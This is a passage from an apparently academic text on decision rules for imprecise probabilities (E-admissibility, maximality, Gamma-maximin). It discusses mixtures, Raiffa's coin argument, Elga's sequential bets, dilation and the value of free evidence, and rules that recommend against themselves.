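1. Fix any $p$ in $K$. Some option on the menu is best under $p$, and by definition it is E-admissible, so it is one of the $g_i$. Since $f$ is not best under $p$, this $g_i$ has higher expected utility than $f$. Putting all the weight on it makes $D$ positive, so $\max_\lambda D(\lambda, p) > 0$.
2. This maximum varies continuously with $p$, and $K$ is closed and bounded, so the maximum reaches its lowest value at some member of $K$. That value is positive. Call it $\delta$.
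3. For fixed $\lambda$, $D$ is linear in $p$, and for fixed $p$ it is linear in $\lambda$. The weights and the probabilities both range over closed, bounded, convex sets. Under these conditions the minimax theorem allows us to swap the maximum and the minimum:

$$\max_{\lambda} \min_{p \in K} D(\lambda, p) = \min_{p \in K} \max_{\lambda} D(\lambda, p) = \delta$$

4. So there is one set of weights, $\lambda^*$, with $D(\lambda^*, p) \ge \delta > 0$ for every $p$ in $K$. The mixture with these weights beats $f$ under every probability in the set.

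Where it applies, the minimax theorem shows that if at each $p$ in the set some rival beats $f$, possibly a different one each time, then a single mixture of rivals beats $f$ at every $p$. Conversely, if $f$ is best under some prior in the set, every mixture of its rivals is worth at most as much as $f$ under that prior, so no mixture can beat $f$ throughout the set.

$\delta$ is the smallest amount by which $f$ falls short of the best option as $p$ varies, and also the largest advantage over $f$ that any mixture can guarantee. It is 0.05 for option 5. It is 0.1 for the sure payoff of 0.4 that competes with opposite bets on two states, and choosing between the bets by a fair coin toss guarantees this advantage.

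In a 1984 paper on games, the economist David Pearce proved the result for the case where the credal set contains every probability function. By his lemma, if a strategy is not a best reply to any belief about what the other players will do, some mixed strategy does better whatever they do. Theorem 3.9.5 in Walley's 1991 book on imprecise probabilities covers closed convex credal sets in general. Schervish and colleagues credit Walley and prove the result again by separating convex sets with hyperplanes instead of using the minimax theorem. They build the mixture from E-admissible options alone, as the proof above does.

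This result requires a convex credal set. In the earlier example of two medical experts, the plan of choosing the treatment according to the weather has no rationalizing prior if the credal set contains only the two experts' probability functions. But no mixture of the two treatments beats the plan's 0.55 under both functions, since every such mixture is worth 0.5 or less according to at least one expert. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, who use the example to support E-admissibility with sets that are not convex, therefore need a reason to reject the plan other than that a mixture beats it.

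### When every mixture is on the menu

Suppose next that the menu contains every mixture of its options. Take any option $m$, pure or mixed, that is not best under any probability $p$ in a closed convex set $K$. Under each $p$ in $K$, some pure option is best, because a mixture is never worth more than the best pure option in it, and that pure option beats $m$. The earlier proof then applies with $m$ in place of $f$, so some mixture beats $m$ under every $p$ in $K$. That mixture is on the menu, so $m$ is not maximal. Since every E-admissible option is maximal on any menu, the two rules now permit exactly the same options.

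A Gamma-maximin choice then has a rationalizing prior too, because every option that Gamma-maximin selects is maximal when the credal set is closed. On Troffaes's menu with all mixtures added, Gamma-maximin rejects the sure 2.35 and selects only the 20/80 mixture. No other mixture can have a lower expectation above this mixture's 2.4, because nothing on the menu is worth more than 2.4 at $q = 0.4$. The 20/80 mixture is therefore one of the best options at $q = 0.4$, so 0.4 is its rationalizing prior. The rules still disagree, since E-admissibility and maximality also permit options 1, 2 and 3 by themselves.

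They do not permit every mixture of those three. A mixture is E-admissible exactly when some probability in the set makes all of its ingredients best at once (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, 2018). Options 2 and 3 tie for best at $q = 0.4$, and options 1 and 3 tie at $q = 2/3$, so the chooser may mix either pair at any odds. Options 1 and 2 are never best together, and a fair coin toss between them is worth 2 in either state, which is less than the sure 2.35. Someone who follows E-admissibility may therefore take either option 1 or option 2, but may not toss a coin to decide between them. The same is true under maximality, so this restriction is no reason to prefer either rule. It does make it harder to say that a person may pick among the permitted options in any way they like.

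### Raiffa's coin

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa had already used a mixture in 1961 to criticize the choices Ellsberg described. Suppose one urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and another holds red and black balls in an unknown ratio. Many people would rather bet on a colour from the first urn. Raiffa replied that they can toss a fair coin and bet on red from the second urn if heads and on black if tails. Whichever ball is drawn, they have an even chance of having bet on its colour, the same chance the first urn offers.

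Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, sharpen the argument by changing the numbers. Their first urn has 49 white and 51 red balls, and their second has 100 balls that are green or yellow in unknown proportion. The person can bet on white, green or yellow. A bet on white wins with probability 0.49, while a coin toss between green and yellow wins with probability 0.5. No prior makes the bet on white best, because either green or yellow must have a probability of at least 0.5.

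Raiffa's argument is widely accepted among economists, but Saito raises three problems with it in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty* (2014). First, the person may not be free to choose the colour, in which case they cannot randomize over it. Ellsberg had pointed out that his questions did not offer this freedom. Second, the person may not be able to stick to the result of the toss. Third, the toss may not remove the uncertainty at all. If we fix the colour of the ball and average over the coin, the person has an even chance of winning. But if we instead fix how the coin lands, the person holds a bet on one colour from an urn whose contents are still unknown.

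For Gamma-maximin, the order makes a large difference. Calculated state by state, the 20/80 mixture of options 2 and 3 has a lower expectation of 2.4. But option 2 by itself has a lower expectation of 1.20 and option 3 has one of 2.28, and the weighted average of these is

$$0.2 \times 1.20 + 0.8 \times 2.28 = 2.064$$

which is well below the sure 2.35. Saito axiomatizes preferences that lie between the two calculations. A parameter from 0 to 1 measures how far the person believes that randomizing removes the uncertainty, and it gives the weight on the state-by-state figure. On Troffaes's menu, such a person would prefer the mixture to the sure 2.35 only if the parameter is above about 0.85.

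Under any single probability $q$, the mixture's expected utility is 0.2 times that of option 2 plus 0.8 times that of option 3, whether the device settles before or after the coin. A defender of maximality compares options one probability at a time, so Saito's second way of looking at the toss doesn't help them. If the mixture is available, maximality itself rules out the sure 2.35. The defender therefore has to argue that the mixture is sometimes unavailable.

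### Is the mixture really available?

Someone who can choose either option 2 or option 3 may still be unable to choose a mixture of them, even though anyone can toss a coin. They may have no device whose odds they know, or may not be sure that the device is independent of the state, in which case the mixture need not be worth 2.4 under every probability in their set. Using the device may also reduce the mixture's value. The proof shows that no mixture is guaranteed to beat option 5 by more than 0.05, so if the reduction is larger than that, no mixture beats option 5 under every probability.

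Commitment is the hardest condition to meet. Once the device has picked option 2 or option 3, the chooser is as uncertain about the coin as before. A person who uses Gamma-maximin would then want to swap either option for the sure 2.35, if it is still available, because 2.35 exceeds the lower expectation of both. They would rather randomize again if they could, but they would be just as dissatisfied with the next result. Kuzmics and colleagues describe this regress and note that such a person may end up with the safe bet.

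A person who follows only E-admissibility does not have this problem. If the device gives them option 2 and the whole menu is still open, option 2 remains permissible and the sure 2.35 remains forbidden. Levi's second stage brings the problem back if the person measures security by the lowest expected utility, because option 2 then has a much lower security level than a fresh mixture.

Commitment matters so much because of a theorem that Kuzmics published in 2017, building on a classical result by Abraham Wald. By this theorem, if people can randomize and will commit to the outcome, expected utility also allows every choice they make under the standard theories of aversion to unknown odds, including Gilboa and Schmeidler's version of Gamma-maximin.

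Kuzmics and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether it matters to people that the mixture is available. Each subject chose once between bets on white, green and yellow. For about half of the subjects, the menu also included the coin toss between green and yellow, which a third party would carry out after the balls had been drawn, so that nobody could back out. Some subjects first watched a video that went through Raiffa's reasoning for each colour of ball. Others watched that video and a second one, which went through the two results of the toss and pointed out that neither gives a known chance of winning. The table gives the share who bet on white.

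| Videos | No coin toss on the menu | Coin toss on the menu |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 37% |
| Raiffa's reasoning only | 27% | 29% |
| Both | 58% | 23% |

After both videos, people were far more likely to bet on white when the menu did not include the toss. This is what we would expect if they found the bet on white acceptable without the toss but not with it, as maximality and Gamma-maximin imply. The difference is statistically significant, but the researchers thought of this comparison only after seeing the data. The rise from 45% to 58% could be due to chance.

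The middle row is more favourable to Raiffa. Subjects who were not offered the coin toss were told they could imagine one, and fewer of them bet on white when they heard only Raiffa's argument. Either they trusted themselves to carry out the toss in their heads, or the argument persuaded them that white was a poor bet even without it, and the experiment cannot show which. About a quarter of the subjects bet on white even when they were offered the toss and given both arguments, which none of the rules permits.

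### Options that are not on the menu

Bradley's objection to the mixing axiom has its full force if the mixture is unavailable. The objection is that, in a choice among six options, it should not matter that one of them would lose to a seventh. Rejection does not usually carry over from a larger menu to a smaller one. For example, maximality rejects Troffaes's option 4 only because of option 5. If option 5 is removed, maximality permits option 4, and nobody thinks option 4 should still be rejected because option 5 was once available.

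A defender of E-admissibility can answer that a mixture differs from other options missing from the menu because it adds nothing new. Removing option 5 takes away a payoff of 2.35 in both states, but removing the 20/80 mixture leaves options 2 and 3, and under any given probability at least one of them is worth at least as much as the mixture. On this view, option 5 is at fault even without the mixture, because for every probability the chooser takes seriously, the menu already contains something better.

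This is a good answer to the charge that E-admissibility makes real choices depend on imaginary options. But it doesn't show that the fault is a reason to reject option 5, because the chooser still has to take a single option, which may be worth less than 2.35. For a person without a device, the theorem does not settle whether two rivals can together defeat an option that neither defeats alone. Defenders of E-admissibility need a separate reason for mixing here. One candidate is Seidenfeld's idea, developed by De Bock and de Cooman, that nobody should pay to have an irrelevant event determine which of two bets they get.

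In Troffaes's example, there is a reasonable case for the sure payment, option 5. Its lower expectation is higher than that of option 3, which has the highest among the E-admissible options at 2.28. Bradley's regret rule also selects option 5, because its expected utility is never more than 0.53 below that of the best option, while option 3 can fall short by 0.60 and options 1 and 2 by much more. If choices must be E-admissible, a cautious person who cannot randomize has to give up the option that does best on both measures.

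However, maximality expresses this caution poorly. Once option 5 is removed, maximality permits option 4, which can be worth as little as 1.25 and is always worth at least 0.4 less than the best option. Option 4 is permitted because it is worth 0.02 more than option 3 at one end of the range and 0.05 more than option 2 at the other. The case for allowing a choice that is not best under any single probability is strongest when the option offers protection that its rivals lack, but an option can be maximal without offering such protection.

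If the chooser can randomize at no cost and stick to the result, and their credal set is closed and convex, then a choice must be best under some probability in the set, and all three rules agree on this. Otherwise, the mixture argument gives the chooser no reason to refuse a safe option such as the sure 2.35.

### Degrees of E-admissibility

An option that is maximal but not E-admissible may fall just short of having a rationalizing prior, like option 5, or a long way short, like option 4. Jansen and colleagues propose a criterion that takes account of the difference. Maximality lets a person defend $f$ against each rival $g$ with a separate probability $p_g$. The new criterion still allows this, but requires the probabilities to lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of one another:

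$$E_{p_g}(f) \ge E_{p_g}(g) \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert p_g - p_{g'} \rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } g, g' \in A$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0, all the probabilities must be the same and the criterion is E-admissibility. If $\varepsilon$ is at least the greatest distance between two members of the credal set, the restriction has no effect and the criterion is maximality.

Jansen and colleagues give the example of a politician who consults a committee of experts. Under E-admissibility, at least one expert must consider the chosen policy the best. Under maximality, different experts can defend it against different alternatives, however much they disagree. The new criterion lets the politician combine the views of several experts if those views are not too far apart.

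They measure distance by adding up the differences in probability across the states, so for a coin it is twice the difference in the probability of heads. A single linear program then tests whether an option passes at a given $\varepsilon$. For a coin we can also work out the lowest passing value by hand:

| Option | Probabilities that defend it | Lowest $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sure 2.35 on Troffaes's menu | at most 0.35 against option 3, at least 0.4125 against option 2 | 0.125 |
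| Sure 0.4 against two opposite bets | at most 0.4 against one, at least 0.6 against the other | 0.4 |
| Option 4 on Troffaes's menu without the sure 2.35 | at most 0.286 against option 3, at least 0.667 against option 2 | 0.76 |

The greatest possible distance in Troffaes's credal set is 0.84, so option 4 passes only when the criterion is close to full maximality.

Jansen and colleagues give an example with the same two opposite bets, the sure 0.4, and a fourth option that pays 0.6 in the first state and about 0.31 in the second. The first state's probability is between 0.3 and 0.8. The last two options both have a lower expectation of 0.4, so they tie under Gamma-maximin, and neither is E-admissible. The fourth option passes at an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.19, while the sure 0.4 needs 0.6, and Jansen and colleagues suggest that the fourth is therefore preferable. This is sensible because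 the fourth option has an expectation above 0.4 whenever the first state's probability is above 0.3.

The criterion is a compromise between the two rules, but it satisfies neither side's principles. It agrees with both rules on a menu of two options, so at any setting of $\varepsilon$ short of maximality, it permits some options against each of two rivals separately but rejects them when both rivals are present, which is Bradley's complaint against E-admissibility. At any setting above 0, it also permits some options that a mixture of their rivals beats under every probability. And nothing in a person's evidence seems to fix the value of $\varepsilon$. The criterion is more useful for ranking the options that maximality leaves than for separating rational choices from irrational ones.

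Jansen and colleagues also measure how much support an E-admissible option has. Its *maximal extent* is the greatest distance between two probabilities under which it is best, with distance this time measured as the largest difference in the probability of any one state. On Troffaes's menu, option 3 is best when the probability of heads is between 0.4 and 2/3, an extent of about 0.27. Option 2 has an extent of 0.12. Option 1 is best only from 2/3 to 0.70, an extent of about 0.03, and its expected value can be as low as 1.12. E-admissibility still permits option 1, but it forbids the option that pays 2.35 for certain.

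With more than two states, the region where an option is best can be long and thin, and the maximal extent then exaggerates its size. The paper therefore adds a *uniform extent*, based on the largest regular shape of a certain kind that fits inside the region, and recommends looking at both. Both measures treat an option as better supported when more of the credal set favours it. Levi would object that the size of a region of probabilities is not evidence for anything, because he holds that the functions in the set are not hypotheses and that the person has declined to weight any of them more than the others.

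## Choices made in sequence and the value of information

When a person makes a series of choices, each choice may be best under some probability in the credal set even though no single probability makes them all best.

A person can apply a choice rule to a series of choices in two ways. They can treat each complete plan as an option, pick one at the start and carry it out. Or they can choose afresh at each step, after predicting what they would do at the later ones. Decision theorists call the second method *sophisticated choice*, and it works backwards from the last choice to the first. The two methods can give different results for someone with a credal set, although they give the same results, apart from ties, for someone who has a single probability function and updates it on evidence in the usual way.

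### Two bets offered in turn

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) uses such a series to argue that perfectly rational people always have precise probabilities. In its example, Sally cares only about money and values each extra dollar equally, however many she has. Someone offers her bet A, which loses \$10 if it rains tomorrow and wins \$15 if it doesn't. As soon as she has decided, they offer her bet B, which wins \$15 if it rains and loses \$10 if it doesn't. She knows in advance that both offers are coming, and she learns nothing about the weather between them. Her probability for rain, $x$, can be anything from 10% to 80%.

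| Plan | Expected gain | At 10% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take A only | $15 - 25x$ | 12.5 | −5 |
| Take B only | $25x - 10$ | −7.5 | 10 |
| Take both | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Anyone with a precise probability takes at least one bet, because A is worth taking whenever $x$ is below 0.6 and B whenever it is above 0.4. Sally's interval extends below 0.4 and above 0.6. If she considers each bet by itself, E-admissibility and maximality permit her to refuse A, since rain may be more than 60% probable, and to refuse B, since it may be less than 40% probable. Gamma-maximin requires her to refuse both, because A's lower expectation is −5 and B's is −7.5.

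The verdicts change if she chooses a whole plan at the start. Taking both bets is worth 5 more than refusing both, whatever $x$ is, so all three rules forbid her to refuse both. Gamma-maximin requires her to take both, and the other two rules permit any plan that includes at least one bet.

Each refusal therefore has a prior that rationalizes it, but no single prior rationalizes both. All three rules protect against sure loss, but that doesn't help Sally here, because she loses no money and only passes up a sure \$5. Mogensen, who favours maximality, counts this as a fault in the rule.

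The wide interval makes the example vivid, but a narrow one would also work. If Sally's probability for rain ran from 0.49 to 0.51, she could refuse to pay 49.5 cents for a ticket that pays \$1 if it rains, and also refuse to sell an identical ticket for 50.5 cents. Accepting both offers would have earned her a cent for certain.

### Elga's case against the repairs

Elga considers several ways to stop Sally from refusing both bets while letting her keep her interval. One is to have her bet according to the interval's midpoint, 45%, which makes A worth 3.75 and B worth 1.25. Elga rejects this proposal because midpoints bring back the precision that an interval was meant to avoid.

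On another proposal, acting narrows the credal set. When Sally refuses A, she discards every probability below 0.6, and B then becomes well worth taking. Elga objects that her refusal is no evidence about the weather. By the same principle, someone who could reasonably wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket would become confident of rain by putting on the poncho.

A third proposal is that Sally keeps the same beliefs but, if she refuses A, plans to take B. Elga compares her with a Sally who was never offered A. When B is offered, both have the same beliefs, face the same possible payoffs and care only about money. He concludes that rationality can't require one of them to take B and leave it optional for the other. He makes the same objection to the view that each refusal is rational but the sequence of two refusals is not.

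Defenders of *resolute choice*, such as David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, disagree. They point out that people who keep to their plans can do better by their own standards than people who don't. Elga replies that if Sally doesn't mind breaking a plan, a bare rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than one against breaking mirrors.

This reply causes trouble for Elga's own argument. If only the payoffs still ahead matter when Sally is offered bet B, her earlier refusal of A cannot make it wrong to refuse B. The fault Elga finds in refusing both bets must then lie in the pair of refusals, but he denies this when he rejects the view about sequences. He could answer that the fault lies in having an interval of probabilities at all, but that is the conclusion he is arguing for. He also admits that he has no further argument that refusing both is irrational, and can only invite the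 reader to imagine someone doing it.

Levi accepted that his theory allows such behaviour. He thought people need not use the same probability function in two different decisions, and that requiring them to would make their judgments too rigid over time. In an earlier reply to Elga, Bradley and the philosopher Katie Steele also argued that Elga's assumptions about what rationality demands are too strong.

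### Looking ahead to the second bet

Chandler gives a different reply in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*. When Sally decides about bet A, what she stands to gain depends on whether she will also take B. If she accounts for this, Gamma-maximin never leads her to refuse both bets.

If she has refused A, she will also refuse B at the second decision, because B has a lower expectation of −7.5 and refusing it leaves her with 0. If she has taken A, she will take B as well, because the two together guarantee her 5, whereas A alone has a lower expectation of −5. She can foresee this at the first decision, so she takes A, which leads to a sure 5 rather than a sure 0.

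The result holds for any interval. Suppose Sally's probability for rain runs from $a$ to $b$.

- If $a$ is above 0.4, the lower expectation of bet B is $25a - 10$, which is positive. She will take B even if she has refused A.
- If $a$ is 0.4 or less, refusing A is worth at most 0 under the probability $a$, whatever she then does about B. Taking A has a lower expectation of at least 5, because she can always add B, and she will decline to do so only if A alone has a lower expectation above 5. So she takes A.

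The proof assumes that Sally expects to choose rationally later, will remember what she did about A, and knows that her beliefs about rain will not change. She must also take A's possible payoffs into account when she decides about B. If she evaluates each bet on its own, she refuses both, as before.

The other two rules don't pass the same test. Suppose Sally thinks there is an even chance that she will take B, whatever she does about A. Then B adds the same expected amount to taking A and to refusing it, so the first decision depends on A alone, and refusing A is best if $x$ is above 0.6. When B arrives, refusing it is best if $x$ is below 0.4. E-admissibility permits both refusals, and so does maximality. (Chandler shows this with a credal set that contains only the probabilities 0 and 1, but calculates under 0, where taking A is better. Under 1, refusing A is worth 7.5 and taking it is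 worth −2.5, so his conclusion stands.)

Whether Sally may refuse A depends on what she expects to do about B. If she expects to take B only if she has taken A, she is choosing between \$5 and nothing, and every rule requires her to take A. If she expects to refuse B whether or not she takes A, E-admissibility permits her to refuse A. She can then refuse B too, and so pass up the \$5 despite predicting her later choice correctly.

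Levi's second stage can prevent this. Suppose Sally measures security by the lowest expected utility. Whether or not she has taken A, she may take or refuse B. Refusing B is more secure if she has refused A, but once she has taken A, taking B is more secure because it guarantees her 5. Foreseeing this, she must take A, just as under Gamma-maximin. Elga acknowledges in a footnote that some security rules have this effect.

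Chandler argues that Elga's test, if it is a good test, counts against E-admissibility and maximality and in favour of Gamma-maximin, but not against credal sets as such. He does not claim to have shown that refusing both bets is irrational.

### Free evidence and dilation

Sally learns nothing between her two decisions. Gamma-maximin does much worse once learning comes into the story.

In 1967, I. J. Good proved that someone with a single probability function never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. Evidence is free, in this sense, if getting it costs nothing and does not change the payoffs. (Hearing the end of a novel you are reading is therefore not free.) Suppose the evidence will reveal which of the propositions $e_1, \dots, e_n$ is true. Then

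$$\sum_k p(e_k) \max_{f} E_p(f \mid e_k) \;\ge\; \max_{f} \sum_k p(e_k)\, E_p(f \mid e_k) = \max_{f} E_p(f)$$

On the left, the person sees the evidence and then picks the best option given it. On the right, they must pick one option for all cases. Choosing after seeing the evidence can't be worse, because they could always ignore it.

Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, illustrate this with two urns, one containing ten black marbles and the other ten white ones. A fair coin decides which urn a marble comes from, and a bet on black wins 3 or loses 1. The bet has an expected value of 1 for someone who doesn't know which urn was chosen. Someone who learns this before deciding bets only if it was the black urn, and expects $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$.

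In the second version, each urn holds ten marbles, and there are ten black and ten white in total, but the person doesn't know how the colours are divided between the urns. The probability of black is still exactly 0.5, because any surplus of black marbles in one urn means an equal shortage in the other. If the person then learns which urn the marble comes from, the probability of black can be anything from 0 to 1, whichever urn it is, because they don't know how many of that urn's marbles are black.

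This is called *dilation*. A piece of evidence widens the interval for some event, and in the most striking cases every possible result of an inquiry does so. Dilation follows from the usual way of updating a credal set, which is to condition each function in it on the evidence. A function on which the first urn holds eight black marbles moves from 0.5 to 0.8 if the marble comes from that urn and to 0.2 if it comes from the other. A function on which the first urn holds two black marbles moves the opposite way. The interval widens because functions that agreed before the evidence now disagree.

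Dilation makes a person who follows Gamma-maximin averse to free evidence. Before learning which urn it is, they value the bet at 1 and would accept it. Afterwards, its expected value could be anything from −1 to 3, so they would refuse it and get 0. Because they foresee this, they would pay any amount below 1 not to find out.

Good's theorem still holds for each probability function by itself. If $y$ is the probability of black in the first urn, someone who used $y$ throughout would expect

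$$\tfrac{1}{2}\max(4y-1,\,0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\max(3-4y,\,0)$$

from looking first. This is never less than 1, and it reaches 1.5 when $y$ is 0 or 1. The theorem breaks down for the set because the person's later choice need not be best under the probability function that they use to assess the value of looking.

### Seidenfeld's better offer

In a 2004 paper comparing Gamma-maximin with E-admissibility, Seidenfeld strengthens the objection with an example in which the informed offer is better in every way. The example uses the opposite bets $f$ and $g$ from the earlier menu, with the same credal set from 0.25 to 0.75. The person can buy a fair coin toss between the two bets for 0.4. The toss is always worth 0.5, so the expected gain is 0.1.

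Alternatively, the person can see how the coin lands before deciding. They can then buy a bet for 0.35, or buy nothing and receive 0.05. Every final outcome is 0.05 better than in the first offer, and they also get information.

Under Gamma-maximin, the person declines. Once the coin has landed, each bet has a lower expectation of 0.25 − 0.35 = −0.10, so they would take the sure 0.05. That is less than the 0.1 they expect from buying the mixture blind.

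They could avoid this if they were able to commit at the start to buying whichever bet the coin picks. Their expected gain would then be 0.5 − 0.35 = 0.15 under every probability, and Gamma-maximin would require this plan. But they would abandon it as soon as they saw how the coin landed.

Sally has no such temptation in Elga's case. After taking A, she also wants to take B, because B turns a risky position into a safe one. Seeing the coin, by contrast, removes the hedge before the person has bought it.

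Seidenfeld claims that E-admissibility, by contrast, requires the informed option. If the person may buy either bet after seeing the coin, the better of the two is worth at least 0.5 at every probability. Buying it for 0.35 therefore gains at least 0.15, which is more than 0.1.

But this assumes that the person will buy whichever bet is better under the probability they now use to judge the offer. E-admissibility doesn't require that, since it permits either bet after the toss. Suppose they expect to buy $f$ whatever the coin shows. At the lower end of the interval, the informed option is then worth 0.25 − 0.35 = −0.10, compared with 0.1 for buying the mixture blind. The blind purchase therefore maximizes expected value under one of the priors, so E-admissibility permits it.

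The claim is true for some predictions. If the person thinks there is a chance $\lambda$ that they will buy $f$, and otherwise $g$, the informed option has a lower expectation of

$$0.15 - 0.25\,|2\lambda - 1|$$

This is more than 0.1 only if $\lambda$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, and in that range E-admissibility requires looking first. Outside that range, the rule permits either offer, because at a probability of 0.5 the informed option is worth 0.15 whatever they expect to buy.

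E-admissibility has less of an advantage over Gamma-maximin if the coin decides which bet is for sale. After the toss, the sure 0.05 is E-admissible because the only alternative is a bet that may be worth −0.10. Someone who expects to take the 0.05 however the coin lands finds the blind purchase better under every probability. E-admissibility then requires them to buy blind and turn down the better offer, as Gamma-maximin does.

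### Permitting ignorance and requiring it

The same dependence on predictions appears with the two urns. Suppose the person loses 0.1 by not finding out which urn the marble comes from, so that betting blind is worth 0.9. Once the person finds out, both E-admissibility and maximality permit either betting or refusing.

| What the person expects to do after looking | Value of looking | Verdict of E-admissibility and maximality |
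|---|---|---|
| Bet in either case | 1 | must look |
| Bet only if it is the first urn | from −0.5 to 1.5 | either |
| Refuse in either case | 0 | must pay not to look |

Bradley and Steele treat the problem as a conflict between three claims: it is irrational to pay to avoid free evidence, it is not irrational to have imprecise beliefs, and every plausible rule for choosing with imprecise beliefs allows such payments. They resolve it by distinguishing rules that permit the payment from rules that require it. They defend a permissive rule similar to maximality, which rejects only dominated options, and prove that it never requires anyone to pay to avoid free evidence. They report that, according to earlier work, no other rule does better in this respect.

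This guarantee can't extend to someone who is certain they would refuse the bet, as in the last row of the table, because paying 0.1 is then better under every probability. The result therefore depends on how sophisticated choice treats a later decision where the rule permits several options. Bradley and Steele recognize that this is open to dispute, and they develop and defend their own version of the method.

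A person may have no reason to be certain that they will refuse a bet they would be permitted to take. If the later choice is up to them, it seems more natural to regard both possibilities as open. But someone who always plays safe when probabilities are vague has good grounds to predict that they will do so again, and if they use Levi's second stage to compare options by their lowest expected utility, they can be certain of it. Someone who follows Levi's full theory will then pay to avoid the evidence, for the same reason that the theory passes Elga's test.

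A rule that merely permits paying to avoid free evidence has only a modest advantage over Gamma-maximin. It gives no account of what is wrong with paying, and Bradley and Steele find it hard to see how the money could be well spent. But it does leave the person free to look at the evidence. Gamma-maximin requires them to refuse it, even though they know at the time that a plan they could carry out would have been better under every probability in the set.

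### Rules that recommend against themselves

In *On choosing how to choose*, Pettigrew (2023) objects to arguments of this kind in general, because an exploitative series of bets shows only how a rule performs in that series. A rule that fails in one situation may still be worth having if it does well in others. We need a decision theory to weigh its failures against its successes, and using a rival theory would beg the question. So he suggests applying each rule to the choice of which rule to follow.

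Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025) apply this test to the three rules in *Choosing How to Choose*. The person does not know which menu they will face, and has to choose a *picking strategy*, which specifies one option from each possible menu. They might be leaving instructions for a stockbroker. The person judges a strategy by the payoffs of the options it picks.

The test for Gamma-maximin uses Ellsberg's urn, where the person knows only the proportion of red balls. A fair coin determines which of two menus the person faces, and the bets with unknown odds come with a bonus of £1.

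| Option | Red | Black | Yellow | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First menu: bet on red | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| First menu: bet on black, with bonus | 1 | 11 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Second menu: bet on red or yellow, with bonus | 11 | 1 | 11 | 4.33 |
| Second menu: bet on black or yellow | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 |

On each menu, Gamma-maximin requires the bet with known odds. Someone who always takes that bet has an expected payoff of £5 whatever the colour of the ball. If the ball is red, for instance, they win £10 on the first menu and nothing on the second. Taking the unknown odds and the bonus on both menus has an expected payoff of £6 whatever the colour. So someone who uses Gamma-maximin to choose a whole strategy must reject the one they would follow by applying it to each menu separately.

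The conflict arises whenever the first menu has a probability between 0.35 and 0.65, so the two menus need not be equally likely. Outside that range, Gamma-maximin selects the same options in advance as it does once the menu is known, because the two bets with unknown odds no longer hedge each other well enough.

This happens because the rule violates independence, and uncertainty about the menu works like a mixture of the options on it. A defender can again appeal to hedging to explain why the advice changes, but that doesn't settle which advice the person should follow. Learning about the menu gives them no evidence about the urn.

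Pettigrew and colleagues argue that a correct theory of rational choice could not make it wrong to choose as the theory says. There are familiar exceptions: Ulysses has himself tied to the mast because he expects the Sirens to impair his judgment, and a theory might be too complicated to use. Neither applies here, because the person expects to apply the rule perfectly and without effort, with the same values and beliefs about the urn.

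Pettigrew and colleagues prove a more general result, which partly answers the objection that this only happens with a carefully chosen pair of menus. Suppose the person has precise probabilities for which menu they will face, spread so widely that, under any single probability function for the states, ties for best almost never occur. Then Gamma-maximin permits only strategies that almost always maximize expected utility under one member of the credal set. If the choices Gamma-maximin requires on individual menus do not fit any one member in this way, it recommends against them when the person chooses a strategy in advance. The result does not cover someone whose probabilities for the menus are themselves imprecise.

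### Using one probability for every menu

If a person treats the menu as independent of the state, at least one strategy made up of E-admissible choices is itself E-admissible. The person can find such a strategy by picking one probability function from the credal set and choosing an option with the highest expected utility under it from every menu.

But E-admissibility rejects many other strategies that consist of permissible choices. In the urn example, it permits either bet on each menu, though it rejects the strategy of choosing the known odds on both. Betting on red is best only if the probability of black is at most 7/30, and betting on "black or yellow" is best only if it is at least 13/30, so no single function makes both bets best. If the person treats the menu and the state as independent under every function in the set, E-admissibility permits a strategy only if one of those functions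 makes its choice best on every menu they think they might face.

That rules out tossing a coin between permitted options in general, since the tosses will sometimes produce choices that no single function supports. It also rules out a precise forecast that one might pick any of the permitted options, if one uses that forecast to evaluate following the rule. An earlier result showed that E-admissibility can forbid a coin toss between two permitted options on a single menu, and here the restriction extends across menus.

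Maximality rules out fewer uncoordinated strategies. With an even chance of each Ellsberg menu, it rejects choosing the known odds on both, because that strategy is worth £5 and another is worth £6. But if the first menu has a probability of only 0.1, it rejects no strategy. When the probabilities for the menus are precise and spread widely, as in the general result for Gamma-maximin, maximality also permits only strategies that almost always maximize expected utility under a single probability function in the set.

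Pettigrew concluded in his earlier draft that nearly all rules for imprecise probabilities undermine themselves. The later paper applies this criticism in full only to Gamma-maximin, and presents E-admissibility and maximality as ways of valuing coordination between choices.

Coordinating choices across menus matters even to someone who will face only one of them. No bookmaker can profit from a mismatch, because the person will never hold both bets. But before they know which menu they will face, an uncoordinated strategy is worse than some alternative under each probability they take seriously. The better alternative may differ from one probability to another, though sometimes a single alternative is better under all of them. Sally's two refusals are worse than a single alternative in this way, and she faces both choices.

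The demand for coordination is awkward for Levi, who denied that a person must use the same probability in different decisions. His own rule, applied to strategies, requires a person to choose as if one function in the set were correct. Pettigrew and colleagues observe that this comes close to treating the probabilities as imprecise in Levi's sense rather than indeterminate, although the person need not believe that any of them is the true one. It also comes close to the view that rational people have precise probabilities but that the evidence leaves them some freedom over which ones to have. Unlike someone with precise probabilities, a person with a credal set still regards many pairs of options as incomparable, so a small bonus need not decide between them. But an observer who saw only the choices this person made under a coordinated strategy could not distinguish them from someone with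 precise probabilities.

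## What a choice reveals about the set of probabilities behind it

A choice rule determines which options a person with a given credal set may choose. An observer usually has to reason in the other direction, because they see the menu and the choice but not the beliefs. If they also know the payoffs and the rule, they can work out which credal sets fit the choice.

### One choice with two states

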